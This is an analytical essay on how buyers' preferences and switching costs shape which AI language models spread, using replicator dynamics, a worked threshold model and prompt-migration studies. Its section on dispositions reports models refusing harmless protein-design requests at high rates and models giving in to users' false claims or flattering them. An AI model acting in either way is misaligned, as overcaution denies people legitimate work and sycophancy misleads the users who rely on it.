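# Switching costs, lock-in and routing: how far buyers' values can affect which AI models spread

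## How buyers choose among AI models, and how their values could affect which models spread

People and firms buy access to large language models, which are programs that answer requests with text or code. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 650 models had appeared on one online marketplace by December 2025, up from about 250 in January. These models differ in skill, price and behaviour, including how readily they refuse requests, how much they warn users, and whether they contradict a user who is wrong. If buyers prefer some of these behaviours and spend accordingly, the models that show them gain users, and their makers gain money to train successors. How far this happens depends partly on how hard it is to change models and on whether a buyer has to settle on one.

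### From developer to end user

Demirer and colleagues describe the trade in models as a supply chain that begins with the developer, the organisation that trains a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the Chinese company DeepSeek. An inference provider then runs the trained model on its own machines and answers requests, charging by the token (a fragment of text, often part of a word). Sometimes one company does both, as Google does with its Gemini models. Anthropic sells its Claude models itself and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and any firm with enough processors can then download the model and sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues found 14 such models that were each offered by at least ten providers.

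Businesses mostly reach models through an API, an interface that lets one program send text to another and get an answer back. A firm that wants models from several developers can connect to each of them separately or use an aggregator, a service that gives access to many developers' models through one interface and one bill. The leading aggregator, OpenRouter, charges 5.5% on the credits its customers buy. It handles requests for hundreds of rival models, so its records are among the few that allow comparison across developers. *State of AI* (2026) draws on 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. Demirer and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young companies building applications, and that programming accounts for close to half of recent use. The person at the end of the chain uses a model through an application, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service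 tool.

The person who uses a model is not always the one who chooses it. A consumer who subscribes to a chat assistant chooses for herself, but a company that builds an application chooses for everyone who uses it. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* recounts that Apple went to Google for its AI models instead of spending the vast sums needed to develop its own. In a larger firm, the technology department usually decides which models the staff may use, with input from other departments. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) describes the questions a firm faces when it deals with four vendors, such as who reviews the security of each and how the finance department reconciles four incompatible bills.

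The people who use an AI model often can't replace it. A customer who finds a shop's assistant preachy can complain or shop elsewhere, but she can't choose which model the assistant runs on.

### Disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves, regardless of its skill. One example is how a model responds to pressure from a user. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) ran the same scripted conversations with 60 models from 13 developers. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows contemptuous. In another, the user asks for a doctor's note for a sick day that never happened, and by the third message says that their job depends on it. Parikh recorded whether each model kept or gave up its position, and how it did so.

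Whether a model held its ground was closer to a skill, and was mostly associated with how new and capable the model was. More capable models gave in less, with a correlation of −0.64 between the rate of giving in and a public index of capability. How a model held its ground was more a matter of disposition, and varied by developer. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings in 77% of the first set of conversations, against an average of 41% across all the models, and they also warned more than most. OpenAI's models warned in 16%, against an average of 38%. These differences in manner largely reappeared when Parikh tested his predictions on six new conversations. However, he decided himself which position a model ought to keep, and some of his cases are debatable. In one, a nursing student leaves in her last semester to run an online shop and asks the model to be happy for her. That case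 alone accounts for a good part of the difference between developers in how often their models gave in on the new conversations. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) also found differences in manner. When requests set helpfulness against avoiding harm, OpenAI's o3 refused outright more often than the other models, while Claude models tended to decline more softly and give some explanation.

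Caution is a second example, and it varies widely among models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, in sets of three that differed only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls. They sent every request five times to each of 19 models. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, refused about 95% of the time, while Amazon's Nova Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 refused the same requests less than 1% of the time. This matters to a laboratory that has a model running a chain of design programs, because one refusal stops the whole chain.

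How often a model refuses is different from how well it chooses what to refuse. Weidener and colleagues measured the second by subtracting each model's refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did best on this measure but came only seventh in overall refusals. A high refusal rate is a disposition, while telling dangerous requests from harmless ones is closer to a capability, meaning something a model can or cannot do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same distinction but notes that it can blur, because an agent may become deceptive only once it is able to deceive. Price is easier to separate from disposition, since two models can cost the same per token and refuse at very different rates.

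A buyer may be choosing the service around a model as well as the model itself. Of the refusals that Weidener and colleagues collected from Anthropic's models, 99.8% had the same stated reason, which they take as a sign that much of the caution comes from the surrounding service, such as its filters, and not from the trained model alone. If they are right, a buyer who gets access to the same model another way may find it more or less cautious. Parikh tested models through their APIs, without the instructions that developers add in their consumer products, so subscribers to a chat application might see slightly different behavior from what he recorded.

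### Value-based selection

Value-based selection is a change in models' shares of use that occurs because buyers prefer some dispositions to others. It requires that models differ in disposition, that buyers care about the difference, and that buyers can act on their preferences. If every model refused the same requests, a buyer who disliked refusals would have no better option. If refusals bothered nobody, the differences that Weidener and colleagues found would not affect sales. And a firm that strongly prefers another model but finds switching too expensive adds nothing to that model's sales.

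There is already good evidence that models differ in disposition. Parikh offers several signs that buyers care about these differences. Developers now tune and advertise the tone of their assistants, users switch partly because of how an assistant feels to talk to, and at least one widely used model update was rolled back for being too agreeable. These observations don't measure how many buyers care, or how much they would give up for a disposition they liked.

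The idea borrows from evolutionary biology, where selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and that some kinds leave more offspring than others. AI models differ in disposition, and buyers who care about this and can act on it cause some models to spread more than others. Heredity matters for future models, because a shift in shares among today's models would fade with those models unless later ones resembled whatever had sold well. *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains how the resemblance could arise. A customer who prefers OpenAI's model to DeepSeek's sends revenue to OpenAI, which produces more of what is succeeding, and a customer pleased with one generation tends to buy the next. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*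 (2026) adds a technical route, since developers often build a new model by further training an old one or reusing its data. The paper assumes this inheritance in its simulation of selection among models and does not measure how much of a disposition survives from one model to the next.

The dispositions that spread may not be ones that buyers would endorse on reflection. According to Marginal Revolution, ordinary customers will push models toward usefulness and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user), while armed forces will push theirs toward obedience. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that people select AI for pleasing its users. Both works argue from incentives and don't test these claims against market data.

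A disposition can also spread when nobody wants it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which twenty copies of one model, each with a slightly different standing instruction, answered an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. A new copy, given a reworded version of a profitable copy's instruction, replaced each one that went bankrupt. When the experimenters fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When they charged for every token and did not fine wrong answers, token use fell by about half and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Long multiplication takes tokens to work through, so the copies that survived by writing little got their sums wrong. In a comparison with random replacement and no money, accuracy stayed flat or drifted upward, which rules out the rewording as the cause of the drop.

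Accuracy is a capability, and five-digit arithmetic is very different from a purchasing decision, but the same thing could happen with caution. If the cheapest models also refused least, a price war would spread low refusal even if no buyer had asked for it. Buyers would be selecting on price, so a rise in the share of permissive models would be poor evidence that they wanted permissive models.

### The replicator equation

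Evolutionary game theorists describe how competing types rise and fall in a population with the replicator equation, and it fits models' shares of use well enough to show how fast selection might work. Write $x_i$ for the share of model $i$, $f_i$ for the rate at which its use grows, and $\bar f$ for the average growth rate across all models, with each model counted in proportion to its share. Then

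$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j .$$

A model's share grows in proportion to how far its own growth rate exceeds the average. In a fast-growing market, a model that grows more slowly than the average loses share even while its use goes up. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), models from the four leading US developers that keep their weights private made up only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, though their absolute use kept rising.

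With two models, the equation reduces to $dx/dt = s\,x(1-x)$, where $x$ is one model's market share and $s$ is its growth rate minus the other's. Suppose each starts with half the market, and the ratio of the faster-growing model's use to the other's rises 2% a month. After 12 months the ratio is about 1.27, which gives the faster model 56% of the market. After 36 months the ratio is about 2.04 and the share is 67%. A small, steady advantage therefore takes years to become a large lead, and longer for a newcomer. A model that starts from 1% with the same advantage has only about 2% after three years, because $x(1-x)$ is tiny when $x$ is tiny.

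Value-based selection is the part of the gap that comes from buyers' preferences among dispositions. If disposition accounted for a quarter of the 2% monthly gap and price for the rest, disposition alone, at half a percent a month, would take the model from 50% to about 54% in three years. Crediting the whole rise to 67% to buyers' values would overstate their effect several times. In practice, it is hard to estimate how the gap divides, because a new model usually differs from its rivals in skill, price and behaviour at once.

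It is also artificial to assume that growth rates stay constant for three years. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most used models at the end of their study had held only 20% of the market four months earlier and had not existed ten months earlier. The equation makes more sense over long periods if $x$ is the share of a developer's whole line of models and the line keeps its character from one version to the next. Parikh's findings on manner, which cover about three years of releases, suggest that it often does. But Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than its predecessors at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, so a buyer who chose the line for that ability could not count on later versions keeping it.

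### Can buyers act?

Even if models differ and buyers care about the differences, a buyer who prefers another model may not switch to it. A switching cost is the money, time or quality a buyer loses by moving, apart from any difference between the models themselves. One claim is that these costs weaken value-based selection, since buyers with only a mild preference will not switch when the costs are high. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a formal model of a version of this claim. In the model, a firm that monitors its AI vendor gains less from finding a problem when switching costs are high, and the vendor then has less reason to fix it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the same dependence further down the supply chain, where firms that have built on one developer's model may have no workable alternative when it fails.

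Figures on firms seem to agree. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a vendor they already used. But satisfied and inattentive customers also stay, so a low rate of leaving does not by itself show that leaving is hard. *AI promise meets lock-in reality* (Wright, 2026) reports an IBM survey in which 71% of 1,000 senior executives said they were concerned that changing AI vendors or models would be difficult. The survey measures concern rather than actual difficulty, and IBM sells technology services to firms like theirs.

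The rival claim is that AI models are unusually easy to swap. Most of them take requests in ordinary language, and an aggregator lets a customer send the same request to any of hundreds of models through a single connection, which is why Demirer and colleagues say that aggregators lower switching costs. A buyer may not have to settle on one model, because a router, which is software that picks a model for each request, can divide the work among several. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of how people judge chat assistants, found that 82.4% of 170 active users reported using two or more models, and it interprets this as a sign that switching costs are low. But the respondents were more comfortable with technology than most people, and starting to use a second application is easier than giving up the first.

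Asimov's Addendum's *Differentiation and personality in AI models* describes one person's experience of both easy switching and lock-in. Its author ran out of his allowance on Anthropic's Fable model halfway through a project and gave the files to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which continued from where the work had stopped. He also writes that Claude has accumulated so much context about him that he has not moved many of his tasks even from his personal Claude account to his company's. He had kept good notes on the project but had no such file for the other tasks.

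The claims may describe different buyers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) treats business customers as dependent on a single provider because many firms have built their systems and data around one, though it concedes that software for moving requests between providers may weaken that dependence over time. The dependence could also grow. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that shared technical standards make it easier to connect a different model, but the memory and stored data that a provider keeps for its customers make it harder to leave, so switching costs can rise even as token prices fall. The OECD, the intergovernmental body that advises mostly rich countries on economic policy, lists low switching costs among the conditions for AI markets to stay open to challengers, and does not assume that they will last.

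## What a switching cost does to selection

Economists developed the theory of switching costs by studying products such as bank accounts, telephone contracts and razor blades. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of that theory, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say that a buyer faces a switching cost when changing sellers means repeating an investment made with the old one. The investment may be equipment, a working relationship, or the time it took to learn the product. Some switching costs come from contracts, such as frequent-flyer schemes that reward travellers for staying with one airline, and some are psychological.

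### Who is locked in

Suppose three people have used the same AI model for a year. Ana compared the rivals last month and still likes hers best. Ben hasn't looked at the rivals. One of them would suit him better, and moving would take him ten minutes. Chloe knows that a rival would suit her better, but moving would take her two weeks of work, and the improvement isn't worth that to her.

All three show inertia, which means staying with the current model for any reason. Only Chloe is locked in, because her switching cost exceeds the gain from a model she would otherwise prefer. Ana's switching cost may be as high as Chloe's, but it makes no difference while she prefers her current model. Removing the switching cost would lead only Chloe to switch. A good comparison of the models would lead Ben to switch, but Chloe would learn nothing new from it.

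A harder case is someone who picked his model by chance, grew fond of its manner, and would have grown just as fond of another. Farrell and Klemperer treat this as a psychological switching cost, and cite research in which people came to prefer products they had already chosen or been given. Calling him locked in seems wrong, because he does now prefer his model. But his loyalty is still poor evidence that the model's dispositions won him over in a fair comparison, since his preference came from having chosen it.

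Farrell and Klemperer also separate switching costs from search costs, the effort of finding out what is on sale. Search costs affect even a first purchase. Ben's case is closer to a search cost, though a seller who sees only that he renews every month can't tell which kind it is.

### Telling inertia from taste

A record of repeat purchases doesn't by itself show why someone keeps buying the same brand. She may always have liked it, she may have a passing taste that has lasted several weeks, or buying it last week may have made her more likely to buy it this week. A temporary discount can help separate these explanations. If a shopper tries a brand because it is discounted and keeps buying it after the price goes back up, the first purchase probably made the later ones more likely.

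*State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) found that buying a brand of packaged groceries raised the chance that a household would buy it again, even after allowing for lasting differences in taste between households. Passing tastes did not explain the effect either. The paper also examined several possible causes, including loyalty that grows with use and the effort of searching.

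The size of the effect is harder to establish. Purchase records don't show what each household was used to before they began, so researchers have to guess. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, propose a method that infers those starting habits along with everything else it estimates. They found that popular simpler methods can make the estimate wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even with fairly long records. AI usage records are mostly short, and most users had already tried an AI model before the records began.

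Some published estimates of switching costs are surprisingly large. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of breakfast cereal in which the average household behaved as if changing brands cost it $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. This figure measures the price difference needed to make people switch, whatever is holding them back, rather than an amount they actually pay.

### The threshold

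A buyer moves when her gain exceeds what moving costs her. Write $a$ for the rival's advantage in capability and price, $v$ for what the rival's values are worth to her, and $s$ for her switching cost, all in the same unit. She moves if

$$a + v > s .$$

Suppose switching to a rival model would cost a firm $600, and the firm compares what each model would give it over the next three months. It prefers the rival's dispositions and would pay $50 for them over that time. If the rival is otherwise no better and no cheaper, the firm stays, and it would stay even if it valued those dispositions ten times as much. If the rival would also save it $560, the total gain is $610 and the firm switches. Its values change the outcome in this case only because the saving covers all but $40 of the switching cost.

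A small preference for a model's values therefore won't make a buyer switch by itself if $s$ is larger. It can tip buyers who are already close to switching because a rival is better or cheaper, and it can keep buyers who were about to leave. The size of the preference depends on the period over which the buyer counts it. If the firm expected to use the rival for more than three years, and expected the difference in dispositions to last, $50 a quarter would add up to more than $600 and could justify the move alone. Many buyers probably don't look that far ahead, especially when the models may be gone within a year.

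### A worked illustration

The example below uses invented numbers to show how the threshold affects buyers' choices over time. Two AI models, A and B, each start with half the buyers. In each period, every buyer draws the rival's advantage in capability and price from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The draws are independent, so a rival that suits a buyer badly in one period may suit her well in the next. All buyers prefer B's values, and this preference is worth 0.1 standard deviations to each of them. A user of A moves to B if her draw exceeds $s - 0.1$, and a user of B moves to A if hers exceeds $s + 0.1$.

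With $s = 0$, everyone picks the better option each period, so B's share goes from 50% to 54.0% in one period and stays there.

With $s = 2$, only buyers with unusual draws move. In each period, 2.87% of A's users leave for B and 1.79% of B's users leave for A. If buyers had no preference about values, both figures would be 2.28% and the movements would cancel. B's values account for about a fifth of the people who leave A, and they also keep some of B's users from leaving. Together these effects raise B's share by about 0.54 points in the first period. B's share gets halfway to its limit of about 61.6% in about 14.5 periods. If moving were free, the limit would be 54.0%.

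| Switching cost $s$ | B's gain in the first period | Periods to cover half the distance to the limit | B's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 points | reaches the limit in one period | 54.0% |
| 1 | 2.4 points | 1.8 | 57.6% |
| 2 | 0.54 points | 14.5 | 61.6% |
| 3 | 0.04 points | 244 | 65.9% |

A period is the time between a buyer's serious comparisons of models. If buyers compare every month, 14.5 periods is a little over a year. If they compare at each annual renewal, it is longer than chat assistants have existed. At $s = 3$, the rise to 65.9% does not matter in practice under either schedule.

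### Why the final tilt can be larger

Write $p$ for the fraction of A's users who move to B in a period and $q$ for the fraction of B's users who move to A. B's share stops changing when equal numbers go each way, which happens at

$$x^* = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

The distance to that limit is multiplied by $1 - p - q$ each period, so the speed of approach depends on the sum $p + q$, while the limit itself depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $q$. A higher switching cost slows the approach by making both fractions smaller. It also raises the ratio, from 1.17 at $s = 0$ to 1.61 at $s = 2$.

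The ratio rises because of the shape of the normal distribution. Near the middle of the curve, shifting the threshold by 0.1 changes the number of people beyond it by a small proportion. Far out in the tail the curve falls away steeply, and the same shift changes the number by a large proportion. For a small preference $v$,

$$\ln\frac{p}{q} \approx 2v\,h(s),$$

where $h(s)$ is the height of the curve at $s$ divided by the area beyond $s$. It is about 0.80 at $s = 0$ and 2.37 at $s = 2$. When moving is free, plenty of people choose A because A happens to suit them slightly better that period. When moving is expensive, few people move at all, and a larger proportion of those who do are people for whom the values made the difference.

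This result is fragile, and several of the assumptions behind it are doubtful for AI models.

Suppose that buyers' draws are permanent, so that if A suits a firm's work this period, it will suit it equally well in every later period. With a switching cost of $s = 2$, everyone who is ever going to move does so in the first period, and B's share stays at 50.5% after that. The switching cost has then stopped selection, and has cut the total effect of values from 4.0 points to about half a point. Real buyers' draws are neither permanent nor completely new each period. New releases keep changing which model is ahead, but a law firm's work stays much the same from one month to the next.

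Large advantages may also be more common than under a normal distribution. If the draws follow a Cauchy distribution, which is similar in the middle but has far heavier tails, B's long-run share is 53.2% with free movement and 52.2% with $s = 2$. In that case, the cost both slows selection and weakens its final effect.

The table assumes that $s$ is a transactional cost, which a buyer incurs every time she switches. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish this from a learning cost, which she incurs only once for each product. If $s$ were a learning cost, anyone who had switched once would know both models and could then move freely between them. B's share would rise above 54.0% for a while, then return to it as more buyers became free to move.

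Every buyer in the model also faces the same $s$. If half the buyers faced no cost and half faced a cost of 2, B would gain about 2.3 points in the first period, nearly all from buyers who could move freely, and would end at 57.8%. Early movement in such a market is weak evidence about the buyers who face the cost. Differences between buyers also affect what firms charge. Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos, in *Heterogeneous Switching Costs*, analyse a market in which one firm starts with all the customers, and find that this firm benefits from the presence of customers with low switching costs, even though it never sells to them.

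### New buyers

The threshold applies to people who already have a model, and in a growing market many don't. A new buyer may have to do some setup, but as Farrell and Klemperer note, that work is much the same whichever seller she picks, so it doesn't affect her choice. In the worked model, 54.0% of new buyers would choose B.

If the number of new buyers each period equals 10% of the existing ones, then with $s = 2$ B covers half the distance to its limit in under 5 periods instead of 14.5, and the limit falls to 56.4%. Growth brings the market closer to the result it would reach without switching costs. Selection could continue even if no existing customer ever switched supplier. *Multiperiod Competition with Switching Costs*, by Beggs and Klemperer, models two firms competing in a market where new customers arrive in every period and some old ones leave the market. Market shares change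 in this model although customers stay with their first supplier.

It is hard to say how many AI buyers are new. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* reports that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27.0 trillion in March 2026, nearly 68 times as much, but token use can grow without new buyers. The survey attributes much of the growth to agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and use many tokens on each one. A firm that replaces a chat tool with an agent may use fifty times as many tokens while staying with the same supplier. If existing customers account for most of the growth, it does little to weaken lock-in.

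New buyers who look ahead may also care more about values than the 54.0% suggests. Farrell and Klemperer explain that a buyer who knows she will be stuck with her choice gives more weight to a price cut she expects to last than to a taste she expects to change. The same should hold for a lasting disposition. Suppose a new buyer of A or B expects to stay for ten periods. B's values are worth 0.1 to her in each period, or 1.0 in total, and she cannot predict her next nine draws from this one. She should choose B unless A's advantage today is greater than 1.0, so 84% of such buyers would choose B. This requires her to believe, without a contract that guarantees it, that B's developer will keep the disposition through ten periods of new versions.

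### Discounts and prices

Sellers know that a new customer may be hard to lose later, so they compete harder to win her. Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model has two identical firms and one customer who buys twice. Say each sale costs a firm $10 and the customer's switching cost is $4. In the second round her supplier can charge just under $14, because the other firm can't profitably charge less than $10 and switching would cost her $4. Both firms foresee the extra $4, so competition for her in the first round drives the price down to $6. She pays $20 over the two rounds, the same as she would have paid without a switching cost.

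When every developer offers the same introductory discount, the discounts cancel and values count as they did before. But in the worked model with $s = 2$, A's developer alone could eliminate B's advantage by paying 0.2 to every buyer who joined. A payment of 0.1 would only roughly halve the advantage, because B's values both attract A's users and help to keep B's own. A developer with more money can therefore offset a mild preference for a rival's values, at least for as long as the money lasts. If both developers paid 1 to anyone who joined from the other, the effective cost of moving would fall from 2 to 1, and selection would go about eight times faster.

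Prices can also cancel a preference's effect on usage after buyers have joined. A firm with many attached customers has more to gain from charging them a high price than from cutting the price to attract new ones, which Farrell and Klemperer call the fat-cat effect. If B gains users because of its values, its developer has a reason to raise the price, and a rise worth 0.1 would take B's share back to 50%. Buyers' preference for B's values would then appear in the developer's profit margin, and someone looking only at usage would conclude that they had no such preference. The developer could spend that margin on training a successor, so the preference might still affect which models come next.

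Farrell and Klemperer add that sellers can exploit locked-in customers through lower quality as easily as through higher prices, since future quality is hard to write into a contract. A model's disposition is probably even harder to specify in a contract. A developer whose users can't easily leave loses little by letting a trait they like fade.

Economists disagree about whether switching costs raise prices overall. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that they probably do, because firms profit from their locked-in customers and compete less hard for other firms' customers. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* supports this with evidence from American toll-free telephone numbers. After a rule change let customers keep their numbers when they switched companies, AT&T and MCI cut their prices, and cut them more on larger contracts, where customers had been more locked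 in.

However, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, found that prices may fall when switching costs are introduced, in a model where customers are only partly locked in. They calibrated it with data on packaged groceries, whose buyers do change brands. *Who Pays for Switching Costs?* also concentrates on low switching costs and finds that they give firms a short-term reason to charge less. *Costlier switching strengthens competition even without advertising* (2021) finds that a higher cost drives some buyers out of the market, and sellers may respond by cutting prices. The results conflict less than they seem to, since much depends on how large the cost is and whether many customers still switch. A price change that affects every developer equally makes no difference to selection among AI models. Selection depends on whether the popular model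 becomes more expensive than its rivals, which the fat-cat effect predicts and the grocery results don't rule out.

### Capability

Switching costs slow selection on capability and price as well as on values. In the worked model, being 0.1 better at its work helps an AI model exactly as much as having values that buyers like 0.1 more. So if high switching costs make buyers slow to move to a model whose disposition they like, they will also make buyers slow to move to one that is slightly better at its work.

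But a switching cost reduces the gain from a large advantage proportionally less than the gain from a small one. If B is better than A by 1.0 on average, it gains 34.1 points in the first period when moving is free and 7.9 when $s = 2$, about 23% as much. The gain from the value preference of 0.1 falls from 4.0 points to 0.54, about 14% of what it was. So if buyers care a lot about capability and only a little about disposition, a switching cost makes values matter even less relative to capability in the early periods than they would if moving were free.

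The lead in capability and price changes hands with new releases and averages out to zero in the worked model, while the 0.1 preference based on disposition favours the same model in every period. This is why B's share can drift so far from 50% on such a small preference, as long as the disposition lasts.

### Early leads

A model that arrives first can keep a large share for a long time even if buyers like its values less. If B starts the worked model at 10% instead of 50% and $s$ stays at 2, B doesn't pass half the market until the 32nd period. With $s = 3$, it takes more than 440 periods. Both starting points lead to the same final share, but for most of that time an observer couldn't infer from A's lead which values buyers prefer.

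In much of the theory, such leads erode. In Beggs and Klemperer's model, the larger firm charges more, new buyers tend to choose the smaller one, and the gap between current and steady-state shares shrinks by more than half each period. They also find that switching costs make the market more attractive to a new firm, even though most customers already buy from an existing one. In Fabra and García's *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, the dominant firm also gives up share by charging more than its smaller rival. Higher switching costs in their model slow the move to equal shares but don't prevent it.

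The entrant's opening is narrow, though. Farrell and Klemperer argue that switching costs make it easy to enter a market on a small scale by serving new customers, but hard to enter on a large scale by winning over other firms' customers. A developer whose model has an unusual disposition could survive by selling to new buyers who want it. It would struggle if it needed a large share quickly to pay for training, and new buyers might then avoid it because they wouldn't want to commit to a supplier that may not last.

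The erosion also depends on the leader charging more than its rivals. Farrell and Klemperer note that if a larger firm has lower costs, it may charge less, and a small early advantage can then grow until the firm dominates the market. AI developers may be in this position, because training a model costs the same however many customers use it, and a developer with more revenue can afford to train a better successor. If so, early buyers would have an outsized influence on which models last, and many of them may have chosen when there were few models to compare.

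## What makes an AI model hard to replace, and what makes it easier

The worked model used a single number for the switching cost, but for a firm that has built on an AI model this cost has many parts, some much easier to reduce than others. Verint, which sells software to customer-service centres, has a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The system ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku until that model neared retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint chose a successor. Verint started with the models its reviewers had already approved on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. It then checked whether each one could write answers in the layout its software needs, how often it was right, how often it said it didn't know, how fast it was, and whether it sounded like a human expert. The paper contains almost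 nothing about connecting to the new model, which was apparently easier.

### Request formats and tools

A program sends requests to a model in a fixed format that includes the messages so far, some settings and often a list of tools. A tool is a function the model may call, such as one that looks up an order, and is defined by its name, description and inputs. TechTarget's *7 best practices to avoid AI vendor lock-in* points out that every provider builds its own interface, which customers have to write code for. It also argues that providers who compete fiercely have little reason to agree on a standard that would make their rivals easier for customers to use.

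Many providers chose to accept OpenAI's format, so it has become close to a standard for basic requests. A customer can often move between these providers by changing a web address, an access key and the model name. Aggregators hide most of the remaining differences. A firm that uses a provider's special features, such as built-in search or conversation storage, still has to rewrite code to switch.

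The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, does a similar job for tools by giving programs a common way to offer tools and data to AI applications. A firm with five AI applications and ten tools might need fifty separate connections without the protocol, but with it needs only fifteen pieces of software, one for each application and one for each tool. The tools also stay the same when the model changes. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 300 senior technical leaders at large enterprises in three industries. Nearly half of the software companies were using the protocol in production, and 19% were using it broadly. Stacklok sells software for running these connections, and it surveyed only people with a large say in their company's AI spending.

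A new model may not reliably produce even a common format. Verint's software needs each answer in XML, a format that labels the parts of a text. Casey and colleagues had to drop both of OpenAI's open-weight models because neither could produce it consistently. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until they added examples of correct output to the instructions.

### Prompts

A prompt is the text a model receives, and a firm's prompts usually contain long standing instructions and worked examples that its staff have refined over months. Most models will accept any prompt, but a prompt refined on one of them may work less well on the next. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measure the loss as

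$$\Delta = A(M_t, p_s) - A(M_t, p_t),$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $M_t$ is the new model, $p_s$ is the best prompt they found for the old model, and $p_t$ is the best they found for the new one. They used seven models and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, among other benchmarks.

| Prompt tuned for | Model that runs it | Accuracy with that prompt | Accuracy with the model's own best prompt |
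|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 | 92.27% | 98.37% |
| GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | 68.70% | 79.47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | 96.95% | 99.39% |

A firm that moved from GPT-4o to o3 and kept its old prompt would get about ten more of the 164 problems wrong than it needed to.

Other experiments found smaller losses when prompts were moved between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took system prompts (standing instructions) tuned for one model and tested them on others in a logical inference task. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and about 90% of individual answers stayed the same. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks and then ran them on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually still beat the plain ones they had started from, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse than the plain ones. So a moved prompt often still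 works, and the buyer mainly loses the extra quality that came from tuning.

The loss also depends on which model the prompt was tuned for. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for solving chess puzzles and swapped them among models. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 helped all seven other models. The one tuned for Flash Lite had improved its own model more than any other prompt had, yet it made five of the other models worse.

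Prompts seem to transfer better from small models to large ones than the other way. In the table, GPT-5 lost 2.4 points with Llama's prompt, while Llama lost 10.8 with GPT-5's. The chess paper cites earlier work with the same pattern. Cheng, Li and colleagues found in *S2LPP* that models of different sizes largely agree on which prompts work best, and they use a small model to choose prompts for a larger one. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the shortest form that one model could still follow. The prompts shortened this way for the small model Gemma 2 scored 96.7% on average when run on five other models. If the pattern is general, a buyer who leaves the most capable model for a weaker one whose dispositions she prefers is switching in the direction where prompts transfer less well.

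### How much re-tuning recovers

All these comparisons use the best prompt researchers could find for the new model. A buyer also wants to know whether the new model with the old prompt beats what she has now. In Verint's case it usually did. With the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored an estimated 12.8 percentage points higher than the old model on the company's own test questions, Qwen3-32B scored 9.8 points higher, and Amazon's Nova Micro scored 9.3 points lower.

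Casey and colleagues then tried to improve the prompt for another candidate, Nova 2 Lite. They rewrote it by hand following Amazon's advice, ran Amazon's own prompt optimiser, and used a program that automatically searches for better wording. None of the five new versions was clearly better on both test sets. The automatic search raised accuracy on Verint's questions partly by making the model decline more of them, and it didn't raise accuracy on the public questions. They concluded that the old prompt carried over surprisingly well. Their test sets were small, so they could have missed a gain of a few points.

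Tursio, a company whose product turns business questions into database queries, had more trouble. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Migration* that its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Rewriting the prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. Even a 2% failure rate matters because Tursio's engineers can't release anything until its tests pass. Tursio had these problems while moving between OpenAI's own models. A firm that has to redo its prompts for its own supplier's next model takes on little extra work by trying a rival's model at the same time.

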